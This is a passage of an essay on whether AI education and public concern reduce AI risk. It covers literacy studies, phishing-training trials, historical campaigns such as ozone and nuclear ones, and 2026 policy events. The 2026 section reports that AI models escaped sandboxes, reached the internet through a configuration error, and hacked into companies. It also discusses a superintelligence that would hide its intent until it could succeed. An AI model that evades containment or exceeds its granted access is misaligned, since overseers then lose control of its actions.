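*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who know less about AI tend to want to use it more. In an online survey of 301 people, 64 per cent predicted the opposite, as did all 36 executives at a European insurance company when researchers asked which customers they would target.

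In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would be expected to give a rating about half a point lower.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical and feel awe at what it does. People with lower scores were more enthusiastic about using AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. In an experiment on tasks that don't seem to need them, people with higher scores were more enthusiastic.

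People with lower scores were more willing to use AI, but they also rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity. AMA's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, cautions that stressing AI's "magic" may lead customers to overestimate it.

Tully and colleagues tested what people already knew and did not teach anyone, so their results do not show what a lesson would do. If the link is causal, teaching people about AI would make them slightly less inclined to use it for human-seeming tasks and slightly less afraid of it, which would work against a campaign meant to raise concern.

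The links were weak. Judging by the published statistics, test scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in students' willingness to use the chatbot and, in a study of 1,000 adults, about 1 per cent of the differences in fear. Some low scores may reflect carelessness. About 42 per cent of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, and failing it was weakly correlated with test scores. Excluding these students did not change whether the main result was statistically significant.

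The result on fear seems to conflict with the late-2024 YouGov survey, in which people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than others. The two studies differed in their questions and participants, but YouGov also asked people to rate their own knowledge, whereas Tully and colleagues tested it. People who feel well informed may not be the ones who score well, so a study of teaching that relies on self-ratings may not measure what students learned.

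### What lessons have changed

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a large language model during its training. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is respectable for a short lesson. But part of the gain may be a general rise in confidence, because people who took the lesson also rated themselves higher at choosing a useful tool to program an AI, a skill only loosely related to the lesson.

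Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points among those who took the role-play lesson and by 0.37 points in the control group, whose material also discussed AI's limitations. The role-play therefore accounted for little of the fall.

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested how well people learn about AI from interactive simulations, which let them experiment with a system and see what changes. It quizzed people on four topics, including fairness and language models, and those who used the simulations improved their overall scores on three. A static version also improved scores in some areas, and which version worked better depended on the topic. Interactive simulations therefore seem useful, but their advantage over ordinary text and pictures seems too small for every course to need them.

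Neither result shows whether people learned to trust right answers more than wrong ones. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested this with high-school students in a randomised experiment from 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Some of the students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All of them then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students followed about half of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, and those who had read it ignored more of the right suggestions.

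That is the failure described in the worked example, in which a lesson makes people more suspicious without making them better judges. The problem may lie with short texts rather than with teaching in general. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, so a lesson tied to a particular task may work better than a general explanation.

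A different approach is to change what the chatbot tells its users. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident, whichever model had produced it. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

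No participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers simulated one by discarding the cases where the two didn't match. People who used one every day might learn to rely on its wording even more, or might stop noticing it.

Better judgement also did not lead to better decisions. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most of them didn't know the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. Across these questions they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Warnings about uncertainty may be more useful outside an experiment, where people could look up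 a doubtful answer or ask someone who knows.

How much such warnings can achieve depends on how well a model can detect its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that, when tested on realistic factual questions, models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used to compare right and wrong answers. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In an example from the paper, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time has to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent. If a chatbot expressed doubt about that many correct answers, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

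Practice with feedback is a promising alternative. Weather forecasters are a standard example of well-calibrated people, because they state a chance of rain every day and soon find out whether it rained. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, since they may never discover that an answer was wrong. A teacher could provide it by giving students a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers, asking how sure they are that each is right, and showing them their scores. In the early research on causes of death, the 20-minute lecture on calibration helped only somewhat, which suggests that repeated practice would be more useful than an explanation.

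Large courses have the least evidence that they work. Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor, has attracted more than a million people since 2018. That is good evidence that people want to learn about AI, but no controlled trial appears to have tested whether the course's students get better at judging AI's answers. Programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are also said to have raised accurate perception of AI risk by 34 per cent, but no primary study appears to exist.

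### Whether training changes behaviour

In phishing, criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links or revealing their passwords. Training against it is a useful comparison for AI lessons because it also tries to teach people when to distrust a convincing message, and researchers have tested it on thousands of employees during their ordinary work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023.

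The study randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four groups saw training material whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing link. The material was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. The fifth group saw only an error message. The training therefore gave people practice with immediate feedback, but only when they made a mistake.

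On average, 1.7 percentage points fewer people clicked in the trained groups than in the untrained group. The choice of email made far more difference:

| Subject of the simulated email | Untrained group: share who clicked | Trained groups: share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

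The value of a 1.7-point reduction depends on the kind of harm. If 19,500 people received an email that 10 per cent of them would normally click on, the training would reduce the number of clicks from 1,950 to about 1,620. That prevents a good deal of harm if each click costs one person some money. But if a single click lets a criminal into the whole network, 1,620 clicks are hardly better than 1,950. Similarly, lessons that make AI users slightly more careful may reduce fraud, but they offer little protection against a disaster that needs only one careless person.

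Employees also had to complete general security training every year, but those who had done so recently were no less likely to click than those who had done so long before. An employer could probably satisfy a legal duty to train staff, such as the one in Article 4 of the EU AI Act, with a similar course and see as little effect.

The results were poor partly because people did not read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. In an earlier laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training. Most experiments on AI lessons resemble the laboratory study, because the participants have agreed to take part and are often paid for their attention. A lesson that works on them may fail with busy office workers who close the page.

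Employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19 per cent less likely to click on later emails than those who received one but did not complete it. Ho and colleagues point out that careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise. They found no such benefit from static pages, and employees who completed several static pages were more likely to click on later emails.

Other trials have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who did not. In a later, smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), the same team found that training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing another phishing test. After interviewing 25 employees, they concluded that the training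 could cause misunderstanding and overconfidence. An AI course could likewise make people overconfident about their ability to spot fakes.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months of interactive training. But in the UC San Diego Health trial, the share of untrained employees who clicked ranged from under 2 to over 30 per cent depending on the email. The reported fall could therefore come from less convincing emails, unless an untrained group received the same ones.

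Even successful training seems to wear off. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on security quizzes right after training but were back at their earlier level four or five months later. In another study, the improvement disappeared after one month.

### How lessons go out of date

Lessons about AI can also become outdated even when students remember them perfectly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, and on its like-for-like measure the best score by an AI system rose from 0.50 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. Students who were correctly taught in the spring that AI systems could solve hardly any of these puzzles would have seriously underestimated AI by the autumn.

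A new version of the chatbot could leave the user in the worked example worse calibrated than if she had never taken the lesson, even if she remembers all of it. After learning to spot likely errors, she trusts 60 answers at 90 per cent and 40 at 40 per cent. Suppose the new version is right 95 per cent of the time in both groups, because it no longer makes the kind of errors she learned to spot. Her gaps are now 5 and 55 points, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 55 = 25 points. Without the lesson, she would still trust the answers at 90 and 60 per cent, and her error would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 35 = 17 points.

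The research on people's misjudgements also goes out of date. Steyvers and colleagues tested people on GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the strongest model in the study by Vafa and colleagues was GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of these with more capable systems. People may still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since fluent explanations remain hard to judge, but they could now be better or worse at it than they were in these studies. Teachers can't get around outdated findings by asking experts what AI will be able to do next year, because experts have underestimated progress too.

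Some lessons should last longer because they don't depend on what the latest system can do. Students can learn that a long, confident explanation is not evidence that an answer is right, and that success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. They can also learn to test a chatbot with questions from a subject they know well, and to repeat the test when the company releases a new version. A list of things AI can't do should at least include the date it was written.

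The proposed U.S. awareness campaign would face this problem on a large scale because it would run for five years. Material written at the start could be wrong within months, and people who had learned it would have no reason to suspect it was out of date.

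## Whether public concern has prevented disasters

The last step in the argument for public education is that people's actions make AI disasters less likely. No AI system has yet caused a disaster, so most of the evidence has to come from other dangers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy claimed that similar concerns had predicted or prevented disasters in the past but named no examples.

A historical case can show a plausible path from public opinion to policy, in which people hear a warning, write to politicians or stop buying a product, and officials then change a rule and explain why. But we can't tell from the case alone what officials would have done if the public had not cared. Comparisons help a little, for instance when two governments had the same scientific evidence but only one faced a worried public. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about campaigns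 that seem to have mattered than about those that achieved nothing.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to campaign for its control. They lectured to civic groups, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and published a popular book of essays, *One World or None*. They told the public that other countries would soon have the bomb, that there was no defence against it, and that only international control could prevent a nuclear war.

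The atomic scientists also fought over who would control atomic energy at home. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The scientists lobbied against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission. Public influence was clearest in March 1946, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed letting a military board review much of the planned commission's work. Alice Kimball Smith, a historian of the scientists' movement, describes a wave of protest, and within weeks Vandenberg accepted a narrower role for the board.

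The protest probably changed that amendment. It accounts for less of the act as a whole, because President Truman also came to favour civilian control, and the scientists advised senators privately as well as speaking in public.

The atomic scientists failed in their larger aim of international control of the bomb. The United States proposed it at the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. American public pressure could do little to change Soviet policy. In a survey for the Social Science Research Council in the summer of 1946, few Americans said the bomb worried them greatly, and a common reason was that they could do nothing about it. The historian Paul Boyer argues that the fear the scientists had encouraged later helped people who wanted more bombs. People who have learned only that a weapon is terrible may support international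 control, or they may want their own country to have the most.

### Aerosols and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The press told Americans that their deodorants might be causing skin cancer. Many people stopped buying aerosols well before the federal government acted. In 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols, and Oregon passed a ban. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

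Governments in Western Europe had the same scientific evidence but mostly faced less public alarm, and the European Community settled for cutting CFC use in aerosols by about 30 per cent. The contrast suggests that American public concern made a difference, although some European governments also had large CFC exporters to protect.

The boycott had limits. Shoppers could replace a spray can with a roll-on but could not easily find a refrigerator without CFCs, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. The decisive step was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that required countries to cut production and, after later revisions, to phase it out. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits public opinion in his account of the talks, but also scientists, the United Nations Environment Programme and American companies, which preferred a treaty that bound their foreign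 rivals too, rather than stricter rules only at home. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 added to the alarm, although scientists had not yet established its cause when the negotiators met.

Without regulation, ozone loss would very probably have become a disaster. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Their model estimates the treaty's effect but doesn't measure how much the public contributed to the treaty. I would be surprised if the United States had acted as early without the boycott, and once it had restricted its own industry, it had a reason to press other countries to do the same.

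Advocates of education about AI can fairly cite the public response to ozone depletion as their best precedent. Most shoppers knew little about stratospheric chemistry, but they had learned which product caused the problem and what to buy instead. Consumers could not do as much about a loss of control over an AI system by changing what they buy.

### The effect of *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and some conservatives feared it would.

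William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast. They found almost no change in views on defence policy or on how likely a nuclear war was. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, among other effects. The two results are compatible, since people can learn that a war would be worse than they thought and still disagree about how to avoid one. Americans had also been reading about nuclear war for years, so most of them may have learned little from the film.

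The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan, who watched it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The historian Beth Fischer counts the film among several influences on Reagan that autumn, along with a Pentagon briefing on war plans and a NATO exercise that seems to have alarmed Soviet leaders.

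Reagan's diary entry is weak evidence that the film led to the treaty four years later. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985, and Reagan wrote in the same entry that the film made him want to keep a strong deterrent. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film, but Meyer has called this a myth. If the film did help, it did so by influencing a president who already had the power to act, which supports educating leaders more than educating the public.

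### The citizen review in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned about what might crawl out of the laboratory. After crowded public hearings, the city council asked for a three-month halt, later extended, to the riskier experiments. The city then appointed an advisory board of eight residents, none of whom did this kind of research. They included a physician, a structural engineer and a nun who worked as a nurse.

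The board spent more than 100 hours on the question and heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the new federal safety guidelines, with some extra precautions and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made this law a month later. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member sympathetic to its work, later wrote a history of the controversy.

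Most of what the city required came from the federal guidelines, and scientists had already voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974. The city's law probably did not prevent a disaster. Other cities without such a law had no disaster, and the federal government relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

The Cambridge debate is more useful as evidence that alarmed people can reach a measured conclusion. Slovic and colleagues used it to illustrate how talk of remote dangers can frighten the public, but eight laypeople with time, access to experts and a specific decision to make reached a conclusion close to the one most biologists eventually reached. This is hard to extend to the wider public, because very few residents spent 100 hours on the subject.

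### Nuclear power and the harm that fear can do

Critics of public alarm often cite nuclear power. Coal kills many more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so greater public fear of reactors than of coal may cause deaths if it leads countries to burn coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power, by replacing fossil fuels, had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971.

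The best evidence comes from Germany's nuclear phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and large protests at home, the government shut the oldest reactors within days and soon decided to close the rest. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what followed with a model of how the power system would have run without the closures. They estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

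Fear was not the only reason countries turned away from nuclear power. An earlier German government had already planned a phase-out, and in the United States orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Public worry may also have made reactors safer by supporting stricter rules, though nobody can know how many accidents, if any, this prevented. Still, the German evidence supports the critics' claim that concern can lead to deaths when people ignore the danger of the alternative. Someone who wants to delay an AI system should therefore consider what would happen instead, such as slower medical research or the release of a similar system by a less careful company.

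### How policy follows opinion

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so this suggests that opinion has some influence on policy. The comparison doesn't establish which came first in any one case, because politicians try to change public opinion as well as follow it.

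In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, however, Martin Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's views had almost no influence of their own after controlling for what wealthy Americans and organised interest groups wanted. Critics reply that wealthy and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes politicians are following. A 2003 review by Paul Burstein found that opinion has more effect on issues people care a lot about. That is discouraging for campaigners on AI disasters, since few voters in Jain's poll treated AI as a top issue.

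### What the concern of 2026 has changed

States passed the first US laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Public support was not enough by itself, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 although polls showed majority support for it. He signed a milder one in September 2025, after a group of experts he had convened published its advice, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of these and a few other states will keep setting the standard companies must meet, because the new Congress is much less likely to override them.

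Company pauses followed incidents more closely than they followed public opinion. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its frontier models in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This pause came weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot explain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents, when told to try to escape, found ways to reach the live internet.

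OpenAI said it had fixed those flaws before it resumed training on October 1, so the second pause may well have made a serious accident less likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses and had not verified the company's fixes for them. Public attention may have made OpenAI more open about these problems, but a model that escapes its test environment gives a company good reason to stop regardless of public opinion.

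The White House accord of September 29 had several likely causes. President Trump and six technology executives signed it after AI agents had hacked into other companies and several of the executives had called for slower development. The midterm elections were also five weeks away, which gave Trump a reason to show worried voters that he was acting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to prevent unintentional hacking by AI systems, like the incidents that summer.

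The accord is not legally enforceable, so even if public pressure helped bring it about, companies can abandon their promises without penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

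Voters had a clearer effect on data centres. In November they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. As opposition grew, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data-centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state still issued some permits, and that Abbott lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. The Democrats who won the races for governor in Ohio and Georgia campaigned on similar promises, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

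In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. This is far above the 6 per cent who put AI among their top two issues in Jain's poll, but voters can call any number of issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found from the network's own exit poll that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

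Abbott's reversal is a fairly convincing example of opinion changing policy, but it has little to do with AI disasters. In an August survey described in The Conversation, 28 per cent of people asked why they opposed data centres mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Fewer data centres might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build elsewhere, and banning new data centres doesn't make the AI systems running in existing ones safer.

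The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would address disasters more directly. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill predates the July break-in and the September warnings, so neither can have prompted it. Three other AI bills were in the Senate in mid-September, when the warnings were widely covered in the news. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of them to advance.

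The election has improved the prospects of such bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, as well as audits when AI systems help build new ones. She may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. If every member votes, overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats had 259 seats at the latest count. In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

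That week a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement filled Central Park and won a vote in the House of Representatives in 1983, but the freeze never happened.

### Whether accidents would teach more than campaigns

Some people think a limited accident would educate the public better than any campaign. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said it may take a warning shot to get a broad audience's attention. Research on risk perception gives this idea some support, since people would easily recall an accident and some would know a victim.

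Drug regulation is one precedent. In the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the American drug industry was struggling in Congress. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and Congress passed a strengthened bill within months.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clear warning may never come (*Will there be warning shots?*, 2025). They argue that a superintelligent system that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the answer was better AI for pandemic defense. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, companies might say the system needed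 to be smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. They point out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government had prepared for it. Thalidomide fits this account well. Kefauver's bill was ready when the news broke, and its best-known provision made companies prove that drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety.

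The claim that a dangerous system would give no warning depends on how AI develops. If systems go quickly from fairly weak to unstoppable, there may be no stage at which one can do great damage and still be stopped. If they improve gradually, some will probably be capable enough to try something alarming but not to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate the gradual case, arguing that people will get used to each small step and stop treating it as news.

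In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". The events of 2026 partly test their view. The response to the Hugging Face break-in was much stronger, and contributed to company pauses, bills in Congress and probably the accord. But they seem to have been right that people would misread warnings, since much of the response was about stopping agents from hacking, and voters reacted most strongly against data centres. In any case, waiting for an accident is a poor plan for anyone who can act sooner, because it works only if people get hurt.

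### The technopanic critique

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that people have already heard too many warnings. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They argue that the media reward extreme claims, frightened voters put pressure on politicians, and politicians then regulate whichever harm seems most prominent. An editor at *The Guardian* told his followers that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI poses real threats and that many critics are level-headed, but they fear that the loudest warnings will lead to laws that stifle useful inventions or require governments to monitor who uses powerful computers.

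Weiss-Blatt and colleagues support this with examples of laws driven by fear, such as those behind the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the surveillance that followed September 11. These were serious wrongs, but examples alone don't show that fear usually produces bad laws. To show that, they would also have to count the good laws that followed a scare, such as the ban on CFC aerosols.

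They also cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. He was wrong, and they say countries have instead managed nuclear weapons voluntarily and mostly peacefully. They leave out binding treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, which followed years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. They also treat survival as proof of good management, though some of it may have been luck.

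Their evidence on AI itself was thin when they published in May 2024. They counted nearly 600 AI bills in the states and nearly 100 in Congress, but bills may not become law, and they conceded that most governments had not acted on the more extreme proposals. Their example of government action was Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which was about privacy. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies, so at least some of the dangers they called hypothetical have now occurred.

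A more moderate version of the critique accepts the long-term danger but puts present harms first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that policymakers had plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Less than 18 months later, the Associated Press described frontier models as writing their own internal code. Present harms may still deserve more attention, but waiting until the danger is close only works if someone notices in time.

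The critique's most convincing point is that public pressure goes towards the most visible harm. That happened with reactors in Germany and perhaps with data centres in 2026, although the fears about data centres were mostly about water, noise and bills and owed little to talk of extinction. Cambridge handled the problem better by keeping its emergency measure temporary and waiting to set permanent rules until its board had studied the evidence. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, similarly argues that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. But Cambridge was delaying only one kind of experiment in one city for a few months, so it would have lost very little if the fear had proved groundless.
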